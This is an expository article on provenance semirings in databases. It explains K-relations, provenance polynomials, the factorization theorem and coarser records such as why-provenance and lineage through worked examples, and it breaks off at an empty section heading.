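# Provenance semirings: recording which evidence supports each derived conclusion

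## Facts, rules and the question of what supports a conclusion

In database theory, provenance is the record of which source facts produced a derived fact, and how. People supply source facts as input, and a query or a set of rules produces derived facts from them. A provenance semiring is an algebra for writing such records. Each source fact gets a token (a variable that names it), and each derived fact gets an expression over those tokens that shows which sources the derivation used together and which were alternatives to each other. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen proposed the algebra in *Provenance Semirings* (2007) while working on ORCHESTRA, a system for sharing data among peers. It covers several older record-keeping schemes as special cases.

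The need for such records grew as data moved online. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009) recount in their survey *Provenance in Databases* that users once trusted a database because they trusted the people in charge of it. On the internet, people copy, move and combine data with nobody in charge of the whole, so one query result may mix data from careful and careless sources. The overseers of an AI system that reasons from stored facts have a similar problem. They would like to know which data supports a conclusion in its world model, the part that represents how the world is and predicts what follows.

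### Tables, rules and trees

A relation is a table of facts. Each row is one fact, with a value in every column. Formally, it is a set of rows, so their order does not matter and the same row cannot occur twice.

Queries build new tables out of old ones with a handful of operations. Selection keeps the rows that meet a condition. Projection keeps some columns and drops the others, and rows that become identical in the process merge into one. Union pools the rows of two tables that have the same columns. Join pairs each row of one table with every row of another that agrees with it on the columns they share. With these four operations, adding a row to the input can never remove a row from the output. (That stops being true once queries can ask for what is *absent* from a table, which is a good part of why negation is hard.)

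Tannen (2017), in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, illustrates the subject with the notebooks of two zoologists. Sue writes down what animals eat, and Val writes down what color animals are. Between them they have five source facts, each with its token:

| Token | Notebook | Source fact |
|---|---|---|
| p | Sue | cat, mouse |
| q | Sue | cat, rat |
| r | Val | mouse, gray |
| s | Val | mouse, red |
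| t | Val | rat, gray |

A third zoologist, Zack, does no fieldwork and computes a table from the other two with a single rule:

Zack(x, z) :- Sue(x, y), Val(y, z)

This is a rule in Datalog, a language of if-then rules over database facts. The sign ":-" means "if", the comma on the right means "and", and the letters stand for any value. So Zack may enter the pair x, z whenever Sue has noted that x eats some animal y and Val has noted that the same y has color z. The repeated y expresses a join, and its absence from the left-hand side expresses a projection, which drops the prey from the result. Two rules with the same left-hand side express a union, and a fixed value such as "mouse" in place of a letter expresses a selection. Datalog also lets a rule use its own output as input, which none of the four table operations can do by itself, though Zack's rule doesn't do this.

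Joining the notebooks produces three rows: cat, mouse, gray; cat, mouse, red; and cat, rat, gray. Zack then drops the middle column. Two of the rows are now "cat, gray", and they merge because a relation is a set. The finished table has two entries, "cat, gray" and "cat, red", meaning that cats eat something gray and that cats eat something red. It no longer shows that Zack reached "cat, gray" by two routes and "cat, red" by only one.

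A derivation tree records how source facts and rules support a conclusion. The derived fact is at the root, source facts are at the leaves, and each inner node is an application of a rule. "Cat, gray" has two trees. One applies Zack's rule to Sue's note that cats eat mice (p) and Val's note that mice are gray (r). The other applies the same rule to the notes about rats, q and t. "Cat, red" has one tree, with leaves p and s. All three trees are as shallow as possible because each applies a rule only once. If Sue's notes were derived by a rule from, say, a table of stomach contents, p would no longer be a leaf and the tree would have another layer below it.

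### What a reader wants from the record

One question about a derived fact is which sources went into it. For "cat, gray" these are p, q, r and t, and for "cat, red" they are p and s. Val's claim about red mice isn't used to derive "cat, gray", so somebody checking that conclusion can skip it.

We may also want to know whether a conclusion still holds when a source is withdrawn. Suppose Val discovers that the mice were badly lit and retracts both notes about them. "Cat, red" depended on s, so it no longer holds. "Cat, gray" loses the tree that used r but is still supported by the tree about rats. Withdrawing any single note from either notebook would leave "cat, gray" supported, since each of the four notes behind it belongs to only one of the two trees. A list of the four notes without the trees would not show this, because a conclusion that needed all four would have the same list.

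Another question is how far to trust the result, and it has several versions. Tannen labels each note in the example with a yes or no, a confidence score between 0 and 1, a security clearance level, or a price that a buyer must pay to use it. Senellart (2017), in *Provenance and Probabilities in Relational Databases*, adds the probability of a result, given probabilities for the inputs, and the number of ways to obtain it. All these calculations must treat "needs both notes" differently from "either pair of notes will do", so they need a record that keeps the two apart. Tannen remarks that tracking joint use alone amounts to keeping a log, and that questions of trust require tracking the alternatives too.

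Many things called provenance *are* logs, and useful ones. The best-developed example is *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for exchanging provenance records between systems. It describes entities (a file, a car, an idea), activities that use and generate entities, and agents who bear some responsibility for what happened. In Zack's case, the two notebooks and the finished table are entities, the activity used the notebooks to generate the table, and Zack is the agent.

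A reader can learn from this whom to telephone, but not that "cat, gray" is still supported without Val's note on mice. The PROV standard lets Zack treat each row as a separate entity and link it to the notes behind it, but Zack would have to work out the links by some other means, because PROV does not fully define when one thing counts as derived from another. W3C says that use alone is not enough for derivation. For example, a painter may mix a paint that never reaches the canvas, and the painting is then not derived from that paint. Beyond such examples, W3C takes derivations as given, "determined by unspecified means".

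That openness is deliberate, and it lets the same standard cover weather reports and second-hand cars, for which no one could write a Datalog rule. The database tradition covers only results derived from a known query or set of rules. This restriction lets it define exactly what it means for a source fact to support a result, so that a machine can compute the record and a second party can check it. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Data Provenance*, wrote the difference as an inequality between "data provenance" and "document provenance".

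### Annotation schemes before 2007

The oldest scheme that provenance semirings later generalized is the conditional table, though it was not called provenance at the time. It appeared in *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases* (Imieliński and Lipski, 1984) as one way to query tables with unknown values and get only correct conclusions. A conditional table has an extra column that holds a condition for each row. In the paper's example, one row lists an unknown supplier x of nails in London, on condition that x is Smith, and another lists Brown in New York as a supplier of nails, on condition that x is not Smith. Together the rows mean that either Smith in London or Brown in New York supplies nails, but not both.

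Conditional tables matter for provenance because of how queries combine their conditions. When a join pairs two rows, the new row's condition requires that both original conditions hold and that the shared columns agree. When several rows merge, the resulting row's condition requires that at least one of the original conditions holds. If each of the zoologists' notes has its own token as a condition, true if the note holds and false if not, Zack's table has "(p and r) or (q and t)" beside "cat, gray" and "p and s" beside "cat, red". Anyone can then answer the question about the badly lit mice by setting r and s to false and evaluating the conditions. Imieliński and Lipski thought conditional tables were mainly of theoretical interest, as a tool for proving that a simpler kind of table works correctly. Senellart credits them with having had Boolean provenance implicitly, before anyone had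 the notion of provenance.

The question came up directly in data warehouses, which gather data from many sources and store the results of standing queries over them. An analyst who sees a surprising result wants to find the rows that caused it. Cui and Widom's *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses* (2000) gives the example of a user who watches for "promising" industries. An industry qualifies if at least one of its stocks closed above the average price buyers paid for it and has a price-earnings ratio below 40. The inputs are a stock market's daily prices, an analyst firm's earnings figures and a broker's list of purchases. On the paper's sample data, the query returns computers and medicine. The tracing procedure then finds four rows that explain why computers qualified, all about one company, BBB: its daily price, its earnings and two purchases of its stock. It returns no rows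 for a second computer company, CCC, because CCC contributed nothing to the result.

Cui and Widom defined "contributed" precisely. For a single operation, the lineage of an output row consists of the largest subsets of the input tables that meet two requirements. First, the operation must yield that output row and no other when applied to those subsets. Second, the operation must still yield something when any one row is the only row kept from its table's subset. For a longer query, a source row contributes to the result if it contributes to some intermediate row that in turn contributes to the result. The lineage of "cat, gray" is p and q from Sue's notebook and r and t from Val's, a flat collection that does not show which notes belong together.

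Every designer of such a system must choose whether to trace lineage after the query or record it while the query runs. Cui and Widom traced it afterwards, with a further query over the sources, and stored some intermediate results in the warehouse in case the sources were unavailable. Cheney and colleagues call tracing on demand the lazy approach. It leaves the original query unchanged and requires no extra work until somebody asks for the lineage, but it fails if the source data is gone. The eager approach carries annotations along while the query runs, as the conditional tables do. This takes extra time and storage, but the record may remain available after the sources are gone.

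Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) split the question in two in *Why and Where*. Why-provenance concerns the source data that had some influence on a result's presence. It is a set of witnesses, each a set of source facts that together suffice for the result. The witnesses for "cat, gray" are {p, r} and {q, t}, so why-provenance keeps the grouping that lineage loses. Where-provenance links each *value* in the result to the cells from which the query copied it. The word "gray" in Zack's table comes from the color column of r and of t, and the word "cat" from Sue's notes p and q. A reader who finds "gray" misspelled can use where-provenance to find the cells to correct.

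Where-provenance can change with the wording of a query even when the result does not. Cheney and colleagues give the example of a travel site that joins a table of agencies with a table of tours on the agency's name to list the agencies that offer boat trips. The name "HarborCruz" appears in both tables, and whether the copy in the result comes from the agency table or the tour table depends on which table's name column the query selects. The semiring algebra that came later does not capture where-provenance because, as Senellart notes, no semiring annotation of whole rows is enough to reconstruct it. A system that supports both semiring provenance and where-provenance must also record which columns it kept and which values it matched.

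The other schemes share a structure despite their different purposes. Green and colleagues ran one query on a three-row table and computed the annotations by several methods. For one row of the result, the conditional-table method gave "(r and r) or (r and r) or (r and s)". They also counted copies of the same result row, as practical databases do when they allow duplicates. With five copies of the row r and one of s, the count was 5 × 5 + 5 × 5 + 5 × 1, or 55. The lineage of that result row was {r, s}. Each method used one operation where the query joined rows and another where it merged them, except that lineage used set union for both. Green and colleagues replaced these operations with two abstract ones, written as multiplication and addition, and kept the unevaluated expression as the provenance.

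## Annotated facts and provenance polynomials

Green and colleagues define a table without fixing what an annotation is, so that one algebra can treat conditions, counts and tokens. They start from a set K of possible annotations and reserve one element, 0, for absent rows. A K-relation is a function that assigns an element of K to every possible row, with only finitely many rows assigned something other than 0. Sue's notebook becomes the K-relation that assigns p to "cat, mouse", q to "cat, rat", and 0 to every other pair, including "cat, elephant".

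The kind of table a K-relation represents depends on K. If K contains only true and false, with false as its 0, a K-relation is an ordinary table. If K is the set of whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, a K-relation is a table that may hold several copies of a row, which database theorists call a bag or multiset. Suciu (2026), in *Provenance, Semirings, and K-Relations*, also uses real numbers, in which case a two-column table amounts to a matrix with its zero entries left out.

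### How queries combine annotations

To run queries on such tables, K needs a second special element, 1, and two operations, written + and ·. Green and colleagues then give one rule for each table operation:

| Operation | Annotation of row t in the result |
|---|---|
| Union of R₁ and R₂ | R₁(t) + R₂(t) |
| Projection of R | the sum of R(t′) over all rows t′ that turn into t once the dropped columns are gone |
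| Selection from R | R(t) · 1 if t meets the condition, R(t) · 0 if it does not |
| Join of R₁ and R₂ | R₁(t₁) · R₂(t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the parts of t in the columns of R₁ and of R₂ |

Each operation turns K-relations into another K-relation, so its output can serve as input to the next.

In the zoologists' case, the join multiplies annotations, so "cat, mouse, gray" gets p · r, "cat, mouse, red" gets p · s, and "cat, rat, gray" gets q · t. (It also gives "cat, mouse, purple" the annotation p · 0, which must equal 0.) Projecting away the prey merges the two gray rows and adds their annotations. Zack's table therefore has p · r + q · t beside "cat, gray" and p · s beside "cat, red". The letters here can stand for any elements of K, such as truth values or counts.

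With a Datalog rule, we can compute the annotations more directly. For each way of filling in the variables, we multiply the annotations of the facts on the right-hand side, then add up the products that lead to the same left-hand side. For "cat, gray", y = mouse contributes p · r, y = rat contributes q · t, and every other animal contributes 0.

One of Green and colleagues' examples joins a table with itself by the rule Q(x, y) :- R(x, z), R(z, y). R holds two copies of the row "a, a", three of "a, b" and four of "b, b". The result holds 4, 18 and 16 copies of the same rows, where 18 is 2 · 3 + 3 · 4. Suciu points out that a rule of this shape, applied to tables of real numbers, is matrix multiplication, with the shared variable as the index of the sum. In this example, the result's counts are the nonzero entries of the square of the two-by-two matrix of R's counts.

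### Why the annotations form a semiring

The requirement that + and · behave like addition and multiplication comes from how databases run queries. A database system rarely executes a query exactly as written. An optimizer first rearranges it, for example by filtering rows before a join instead of after it, using identities that guarantee the same result. If annotations broke those identities, the recorded provenance would depend on the order in which the system joined the tables.

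Green and colleagues' Proposition 3.4 settles which annotations are safe. The usual identities hold for all K-relations if and only if K, with its two operations and two special elements, is a commutative semiring. The identities and the laws match up almost line by line:

| Identity for queries | Law for annotations |
|---|---|
| The grouping and order of unions do not matter | (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), a + b = b + a |
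| Union with an empty table changes nothing | a + 0 = a |
| The grouping and order of joins do not matter | (a · b) · c = a · (b · c), a · b = b · a |
| Join distributes over union | a · (b + c) = a · b + a · c |
| Selecting with a condition that is always true changes nothing | a · 1 = a |
| Selecting with a condition that is never true leaves an empty table | a · 0 = 0 |

The right-hand column gives the complete definition of a commutative semiring. The proposition also includes identities stating that projections and selections commute with each other and with unions and joins, where the relations' columns allow it, but these identities add no further laws.

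An example with three tables shows why the identities force the laws. The tables have the same columns, and each contains only the row "cat, mouse", annotated a in the first table, b in the second and c in the third. Joining the first table with the union of the other two gives the row the annotation a · (b + c). Joining the first table with each of the others separately, then taking the union of the results, gives a · b + a · c. If the two queries must agree whatever the tables contain, these expressions must be equal for every a, b and c in K. The same argument works for the other lines. Conversely, the rules for the table operations turn each identity into an equation between sums and products, which follows from the laws.

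Definitions of a semiring differ slightly between authors. Sen, Maniu and Senellart (2025), in *ProvSQL*, do not require a · b = b · a, so the word "commutative" is needed to add that law. Databases need it because multiplication abstracts "and", as Badia, Noguera and colleagues (2026) remark in *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings*. None of the laws involves subtraction or division. Subtraction is not needed because the four table operations never take anything away.

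Green and colleagues violated the semiring law a · 0 = 0 when they annotated rows with lineage. They used set union for both operations and the empty set for both 0 and 1, which makes a · 0 equal to a. *Containment of Conjunctive Queries on Annotated Relations* (Green, 2009) later corrected this by adding a separate element for absent rows.

The list omits two identities that hold for ordinary tables, where the union or join of a table with itself is the same table. An operation with this property is idempotent. Requiring idempotence here would force a + a = a and a · a = a, which fail for counts, since 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 · 5 = 25. Green and colleagues left the two identities out so that the algebra would cover tables with duplicates. As a result, some queries that return the same rows get different records.

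### One query, several kinds of annotation

Green and colleagues' main test case is a three-row table with columns A, B and C. Its tokens p, r and s are unrelated to the zoologists' notes.

| Row | Token | Number of copies | Probability that the row is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | p | 2 | 0.6 |
| d, b, e | r | 5 | 0.5 |
| f, g, e | s | 1 | 0.1 |

The query joins this table's A–B pairs with its B–C pairs on B, and its A–C pairs with its B–C pairs on C. It then takes the union of the two results and keeps only columns A and C.

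Consider how it arrives at the row "d, e". In the half that joins on B, the pair "d, b" comes from r and meets the pair "b, e", which also comes from r. That contributes r · r. In the half that joins on C, the pair "d, e" comes from r and meets both "b, e" from r and "g, e" from s, for r · r and r · s. Adding everything up gives

r · r + r · r + r · s

Evaluating this expression in two different semirings gives the condition and the count of 55 that the earlier methods produced for this row. Conditional tables use logical expressions, with "or" as addition, "and" as multiplication, false as 0 and true as 1, and the expression simplifies to r. Multisets use whole numbers with ordinary arithmetic, which gives 55.

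In a probabilistic database, the annotations are events, meaning sets of possible states of the database. The token r stands for the event that the row "d, b, e" is present, + is union, · is intersection, 0 is the impossible event and 1 is the certain one. The expression again simplifies to r, so "d, e" is present with probability 0.5. The probability has to be calculated after the events are combined. Putting the probabilities straight into the expression would give 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.05, or 0.55, which is wrong because the three derivations overlap.

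The full result has five rows. If the presence of each source row is independent of the others, the values are as follows:

| Result | Condition | Copies | Probability | Unevaluated expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | p | 8 | 0.6 | 2p² |
| a, e | p and r | 10 | 0.3 | pr |
| d, c | p and r | 10 | 0.3 | pr |
| d, e | r | 55 | 0.5 | 2r² + rs |
| f, e | s | 7 | 0.1 | 2s² + rs |

### Provenance polynomials

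The entries in the last column are provenance polynomials. Let X be the set of tokens, one for each source fact. The semiring N[X] contains all polynomials with variables in X and whole-number coefficients. It has the usual addition and multiplication of polynomials, but no subtraction. We compute provenance by annotating each source fact with its own token, choosing N[X] as K, and applying the rules for the table operations.

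Read aloud, 2r² + rs goes like this: there are three ways to derive "d, e"; two of them use the source fact r twice, and the remaining one uses r and s once each. An exponent counts how often a single derivation uses a source fact. A coefficient counts the derivations that use exactly the same facts the same number of times. In terms of derivation trees, one multiplies the tokens at the leaves of each tree and then adds up the trees. (Recursive rules can produce infinitely many trees, and a polynomial then has to give way to an infinite power series.)

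Zack's table is simpler. The polynomial pr + qt has one term for each of the two derivation trees of "cat, gray", and ps represents the only tree of "cat, red". These polynomials have no exponents because Zack's rule uses each notebook once, and no coefficients because no two derivations use the same notes.

Even without their exponents and coefficients, the polynomials are useful because they group source facts into terms. In Green and colleagues' table, "d, e" and "f, e" have the same lineage, {r, s}. Their polynomials, 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs, show that r alone is enough for "d, e" and s alone is enough for "f, e". Someone who stops trusting s can therefore keep "d, e" but not "f, e". Green and colleagues suggested the name "how-provenance" for this kind of record.

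A polynomial leaves out some details of the computation, including the order of its steps. In Cheney and colleagues' travel site example, one query lists the cities where each agency offers tours, assuming that every agency offers tours in its home city. For BayTours in San Francisco, the calculation yields t₁ · (t₁ + t₃), where t₁ is the agency's own entry and t₃ is its cable car tour. By the distributive law, this equals t₁² + t₁t₃. The first form reflects a query that pools two lists and then joins, while a query that joins twice and then pools would give the second. Because the two forms are the same polynomial, it can't show which order was used. This is intentional, since a query optimizer must be able to change the order.

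### Compute once, evaluate later

The other columns of the results table can be calculated from the last one without running the query again. Setting p = 2, r = 5 and s = 1 gives the number of copies. Then 2r² + rs is 2 · 25 + 5 · 1 = 55, as before, and the other four polynomials come to 8, 10, 10 and 7. Green and colleagues proved that this works for every query built from the table operations and every commutative semiring. Their theorem depends on two propositions.

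A homomorphism is a map h from one semiring to another that preserves addition, multiplication, 0 and 1: h(a + b) = h(a) + h(b), h(a · b) = h(a) · h(b), h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. By Proposition 3.5, applying a map between commutative semirings to the annotations before a query gives the same result as applying it afterwards, for every query and every table, if and only if the map is a homomorphism. The "if" direction holds because queries only add and multiply annotations, and a homomorphism preserves both operations.

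Mapping a row's count to whether the row is present at all is a homomorphism, so we can discard duplicates before or after the query and get the same result. Mapping the count to whether the row has at least two copies is not a homomorphism. If two tables each contain one copy of a row, applying this map before taking their union gives "false or false", which is false. Applying it afterward gives true, because the union contains two copies. A record reduced by such a map would be unreliable because the result can depend on when the map is applied.

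Proposition 4.2 states that, for any commutative semiring K and any assignment of elements of K to the tokens in X, exactly one homomorphism from N[X] to K agrees with that assignment. The homomorphism is unique because a polynomial is built from tokens by addition and multiplication, so the values of the tokens determine the value of the polynomial. (A coefficient such as 2 means adding two copies of the term.) It exists because two expressions count as the same polynomial only when the semiring laws make them equal, and those laws also hold in K, so both expressions evaluate to the same element. Algebraists therefore call N[X] the commutative semiring freely generated by X.

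Putting the propositions together gives the factorization theorem (Theorem 4.3). For a table R with annotations in K, let R̄ be the same table with a separate token on each row, and let v assign to each token the annotation that its row had in R. Then for every query q,

q(R) = Eval_v(q(R̄))

where Eval_v is the unique homomorphism that extends v. One can run the query once on tokens and substitute values afterwards, as often as one likes and for purposes that nobody had in mind when the query ran.

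The values can be non-numeric, such as security levels. *On the Impact of Provenance Semiring Theory* (Senellart, 2024) uses a table of seven employees of an intelligence agency, each with a security level, and a query that checks whether any city has at least two of them. The polynomial has one term for each pair of colleagues in the same city: t₁t₂ for New York, t₃t₅ + t₃t₆ + t₅t₆ for Paris and t₄t₇ for Berlin. Evaluating it with · as the stricter of two levels and + as the more lenient gives the clearance needed to see the answer. The New York pair consists of an unclassified entry and a restricted one, so its term is restricted. Every other term is stricter, so the answer is restricted.

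Senellart built the database extension ProvSQL on this theorem. It gives each source row a random identifier as its token and computes with these tokens. To get security levels or counts, users later supply a table of values and a description of the two operations. Because the database language SQL allows a table to list the same row several times, Sen and colleagues changed the definition of a K-relation to a multiset of annotated rows. They support their results with proofs in the proof assistant Lean 4. Under their definition, Zack's table can list "cat, gray" twice, once with pr and once with qt, and a query adds the two annotations only when it removes duplicates.

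N[X] is the most general of the annotation schemes that use a commutative semiring. Every such scheme evaluates these polynomials, so none can distinguish two results that have the same polynomial. The theorem does not cover other schemes, such as where-provenance, which tracks single values rather than whole rows.

### Equivalent queries with different polynomials

Suppose Zack wants to copy Sue's notebook. Here are two rules that would do it:

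Eats(x, y) :- Sue(x, y)

Eats(x, y) :- Sue(x, y), Sue(x, z)

The longer rule has an extra condition, that x eats some animal z. Any x and y that satisfy the first condition also satisfy this one, with z equal to y, so the two rules produce the same rows from any notebook, but with different provenance. The row "cat, mouse" has the polynomial p under the short rule and p² + pq under the long one, because z can be the mouse or the rat. Cheney and colleagues apply the same pair of queries to a table of numbers and get t in one case and t² + t · t′ in the other.

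This happens because addition and multiplication of polynomials are not idempotent. Joining the notebook with itself squares its token, and listing the short rule twice gives 2p instead of p. Green showed that two queries, each made up of one or more non-recursive rules with the same left-hand side, have the same polynomials on every database only if they differ at most in variable names and the order of conditions and rules. An optimizer that must preserve polynomials can therefore reorder a query but cannot remove a redundant condition.

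Green also showed that if two single-rule queries each use no table more than once, they return the same rows on every database only when they are the same query up to renaming and reordering. Rewording a rule like Zack's original one without changing the rows it returns therefore leaves the provenance unchanged, as long as the new version uses no notebook more than once.

There are good reasons to regard the difference as information. The long rule combines the mouse note with the rat note in deriving "cat, mouse", and a record of how a machine reached its result should include that. The difference is also visible in any database that keeps duplicates. With one copy of each of Sue's notes, the short rule yields "cat, mouse" once and the long rule yields it twice. Green proved that two queries always have the same polynomials if and only if they always produce the same number of copies. This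 is because two different polynomials take different values for some choice of whole numbers, so a difference in provenance on one database shows up as a difference in counts on another.

N[X] also has a computational benefit. Deciding whether two single-rule queries are equivalent on ordinary tables is NP-complete, according to Badia and colleagues' summary of known results. For N[X], it is only as hard as graph isomorphism (deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels), which is not believed to be NP-complete.

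The argument for calling it a defect is that most readers want to know what supports the claim that cats eat mice. Sue's note about mice supports it and her note about rats is irrelevant, yet q appears in the record because of a clumsy rule. The rule also changes values computed from the record, even though nothing about cats, mice or Sue's reliability has changed. Tannen gives each of Sue's notes a confidence of 0.9, multiplies confidences for joint use and takes the highest among alternatives. The short rule then gives "cat, mouse" a confidence of 0.9, and the long rule gives it 0.81. At Tannen's price of ten dollars a note, the same fact costs ten dollars by the short rule and twenty by the long one.

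I think both sides are right about different things, and that the mistake is treating a record of a computation as a measure of evidence.

A reader who needs only the evidence can extract a part of the record that does not depend on how the rule is worded. The smallest set of notes that suffices for "cat, mouse" is {p} under either rule. Cheney and colleagues credit Buneman, Khanna and Tan with proving that such minimal witnesses are the same for all equivalent queries.

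Amsterdamer, Deutch and colleagues (2011), in *On Provenance Minimization*, developed a remedy that stays closer to the polynomials. They define the core provenance of a result as the part that appears in the computation of every equivalent query. For "cat, mouse" it can contain no more than p, since the short rule uses nothing else. They show how to rewrite a query into an equivalent one whose provenance is the core for every row of the result. That query may not be the fastest to run, so they also give algorithms that find the core of a single result afterwards, whichever equivalent query produced it. A system can therefore store the polynomial of the query it ran and reduce it when somebody asks about support. It could not recover the full polynomial from the core, because p alone doesn't show that the rule involved the rats.

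## Coarser records and what each one loses

Most questions about a conclusion can be answered without its full polynomial, and the schemes in use before 2007 recorded less than that. Green arranged several of them in a hierarchy below N[X]. Each step down is a homomorphism that leaves single tokens unchanged and makes some different records equal. Since homomorphisms commute with queries, a system gets the same result whether it computes polynomials and then reduces them or computes with the coarser records throughout. The polynomial can't be recovered from a coarser record, because many polynomials reduce to the same one.

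Tannen traces the polynomial 2x²y + xy + 5y² + xz down the hierarchy. It represents nine derivations of one fact. Two use x twice and y once, one uses x and y once each, five use y twice, and one uses x and z.

| Semiring | Law added to those of N[X] | Record of the example | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| N[X] | none | 2x²y + xy + 5y² + xz | bag of bags |
| B[X] | a + a = a | x²y + xy + y² + xz | set of bags |
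| Trio(X) | x · x = x for single tokens | 3xy + 5y + xz | bag of sets |
| Why(X) | both of the above | xy + y + xz | set of sets |
| Sorp(X) | a + ab = a | xy + y² + xz | set of minimal bags |
| PosBool(X) | a + ab = a and a · a = a | y + xz | set of minimal sets |
| Lineage | a + b = a · b, unless a or b is 0 | x, y, z | set |

In the last column, the inner collection holds the sources that one derivation uses, and the outer collection holds the derivations. A bag keeps repeats and a set drops them.

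### Dropping counts and repeats

B[X] drops the coefficients. It still records every combination of sources and how often a derivation uses each source, but not how many derivations use the same combination (for example, that five use y twice), so it can't be used to count copies. This doesn't matter where a second identical derivation changes nothing, as with the clearance needed to see a fact, its best confidence score or its lowest price. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) describes B[X] as the free semiring with idempotent addition, so its records can replace full polynomials in any scheme where a + a = a.

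Trio(X) drops the exponents instead. Green modeled it on the records of Trio, a database system for uncertain data. In the example, 2x²y becomes 2xy, which combines with xy to give 3xy. All nine derivations are still counted (3 + 5 + 1), but one can't tell whether a derivation used y once or twice. Copy counts are reliable only when each source row has a single copy. For the row "d, e" in the 2007 test case, with r = 5 and s = 1, the polynomial 2r² + rs correctly gave 55 copies, whereas 2r + rs gives 15.

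Badia and colleagues point out that neither operation of Trio(X) is idempotent. Cheney and colleagues describe its multiplication as idempotent, but this holds only for products of tokens. For example, when exponents are dropped, (x + y) · (x + y) equals x + 2xy + y, not x + y.

Dropping both coefficients and exponents, in either order, gives why-provenance. The example becomes xy + y + xz, or, as witnesses, {x, y}, {y} and {x, z}. Addition is now set union, and multiplication takes the union of each witness on one side with each witness on the other. Why-provenance records which groups of sources the derivations used, but not how many derivations used each group or how many times a derivation used each source. In the travel site example, BayTours in San Francisco has the witnesses {t₁} and {t₁, t₃}, which don't show that one derivation used the agency's own entry twice.

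Why-provenance lists only the sets of sources that come from derivations, not every set that would suffice. Of the 32 possible sets of the zoologists' five notes, 14 are enough for "cat, gray" because they contain p and r, or q and t. Why-provenance lists only {p, r} and {q, t}. Cheney and colleagues proved that every sufficient set contains one of the listed witnesses, so all the sufficient sets can be worked out from the witnesses.

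### Absorption and minimal witnesses

In Tannen's example, the witness {x, y} contains the witness {y}. Since y alone is enough to derive the fact, a reader who wants to know what the fact depends on can ignore the derivation that also uses x. The absorption law, a + ab = a, removes such redundant derivations. It reduces xy + y + xz to y + xz, whose terms correspond to the minimal witnesses {y} and {x, z}.

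The law keeps {x, z}, which is a separate ground for the fact. Dropping {x, y} can't mislead anyone who withdraws sources, because if x and y both remain after a withdrawal, {y} still supports the fact.

Minimal witnesses form a semiring, PosBool(X). The sum of two records consists of all their witnesses except those that contain another. The product consists of the unions of each pair of witnesses, one from each record, again leaving out any that contain another. Multiplying y + xz by x + y, for instance, first gives xy, y, xz and xyz. Both xy and xyz contain y, so the product is y + xz. Green identifies this algebra with that of Boolean expressions built from "and" and "or" without "not", where logically equivalent expressions count as equal. The conditions in the conditional tables of the zoologists' example are expressions of this kind, and the labels that some truth maintenance systems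 put on a reasoner's beliefs follow the same algebra.

Equivalent queries have the same minimal witnesses, even if they are written differently. Cheney and colleagues prove this by showing that the minimal witnesses in the why-provenance are exactly the sufficient sets that contain no smaller sufficient set. Whether a set suffices depends only on which rows the query returns from it, and equivalent queries return the same rows.

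An optimizer therefore has the same freedom under PosBool(X) as with ordinary tables, but much less under why-provenance. Green showed that, apart from conditions repeated word for word, two single-rule queries have the same why-provenance on every database only if they are the same up to renaming and reordering. This is almost as strict as the requirement for full polynomials, but in queries with several rules, why-provenance at least lets an optimizer delete a duplicate rule.

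Applying absorption but keeping the exponents gives Sorp(X). Here xy absorbs x²y, because xy uses x only once. But y² does not absorb xy, because y² uses y twice and xy uses it only once. The example becomes xy + y² + xz.

The exponents matter when using a source twice costs more than using it once. Tannen's pricing rule adds the prices of sources used together and takes the cheapest alternative. Suppose x costs 4 dollars, y 10 and z 20. The cheapest derivation in the full polynomial is xy, at 14 dollars, and Sorp(X) gives the same answer. PosBool(X) gives 10 dollars, the price of y alone, but every derivation that uses only y uses it twice and so costs 20 dollars. PosBool(X) causes the same problem with confidence scores, which are multiplied. Tannen recommends Sorp(X) for such calculations, and also for recursive rules, where absorption keeps the record finite.

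(Whether 14 dollars is the *right* price is another matter. A seller who charges once per source, however often a query uses it, should charge 10.)

Neither absorptive semiring can be used to count copies, because absorption reduces a + a · b to a. If one source has five copies and another has one, the correct count is 5 + 5 · 1 = 10, but absorption would give 5.

### Lineage

Lineage combines the witnesses into a single list of sources. For Tannen's example the list is x, y, z. Any source missing from the list took part in no derivation, so the list can be used to rule sources out. It doesn't show whether the fact needs all three sources or could be derived from just one.

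Here are the records of the two rows in the 2007 test case that share the lineage {r, s}:

| Record | "d, e" | "f, e" |
|---|---|---|
| N[X] | 2r² + rs | 2s² + rs |
| B[X] and Sorp(X) | r² + rs | s² + rs |
| Trio(X) | 2r + rs | 2s + rs |
| Why-provenance | {r}, {r, s} | {s}, {r, s} |
| Minimal witnesses | {r} | {s} |
| Lineage | {r, s} | {r, s} |

With the polynomials, an overseer who stops trusting either r or s knows which of the two rows to drop. All the other records in the table except lineage lead to the same decision. With lineage alone, the overseer would have to treat the two rows alike, and so would either keep an unsupported row or discard a supported one.

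Cheney and colleagues conclude that no function can compute lineage from minimal witnesses, and Zack's two rules for copying Sue's notebook are the kind of example they use. Both rules give "cat, mouse" the minimal witness {p}, but its lineage is {p} under the short rule and {p, q} under the long one. Lineage and minimal witnesses can both be computed from why-provenance, lineage by flattening and minimal witnesses by absorption.

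Green added a separate element, ⊥, to lineage to represent absent rows. The empty set can then represent rows that are present without any sources, such as "dog, brown" if Zack's query adds it directly. Joining anything with ⊥ gives ⊥, and merging a row with ⊥ leaves its lineage unchanged. Why-provenance doesn't need this extra element, because an absent row has no witnesses, while a row that needs no sources has one witness, the empty set.

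"Why-provenance" has two meanings in this literature. Green and colleagues used it for the flat set in 2007. Green's later paper calls the flat set "lineage" and reserves "why-provenance" for sets of witnesses. Recent work follows the later usage, including *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) and *Why-Provenance for Datalog with Negation* (Bogaerts, Calautti and colleagues, 2025), which defines why-provenance by collecting the set of leaves of each derivation tree.

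"Lineage" is even more ambiguous. Tannen lists three uses of the word: the flat set, minimal witnesses in work on probabilistic databases, and Trio's bags of witnesses. *PUG* (2018), on a system that explains why a query did or did not return a row, also mentions "Lineage semiring" as a name for PosBool(X). The ambiguity can change a decision, because the conclusion may well survive the loss of s if {r, s} is a flat set, but not if {r, s} is the only minimal witness.

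### Which record an auditor needs

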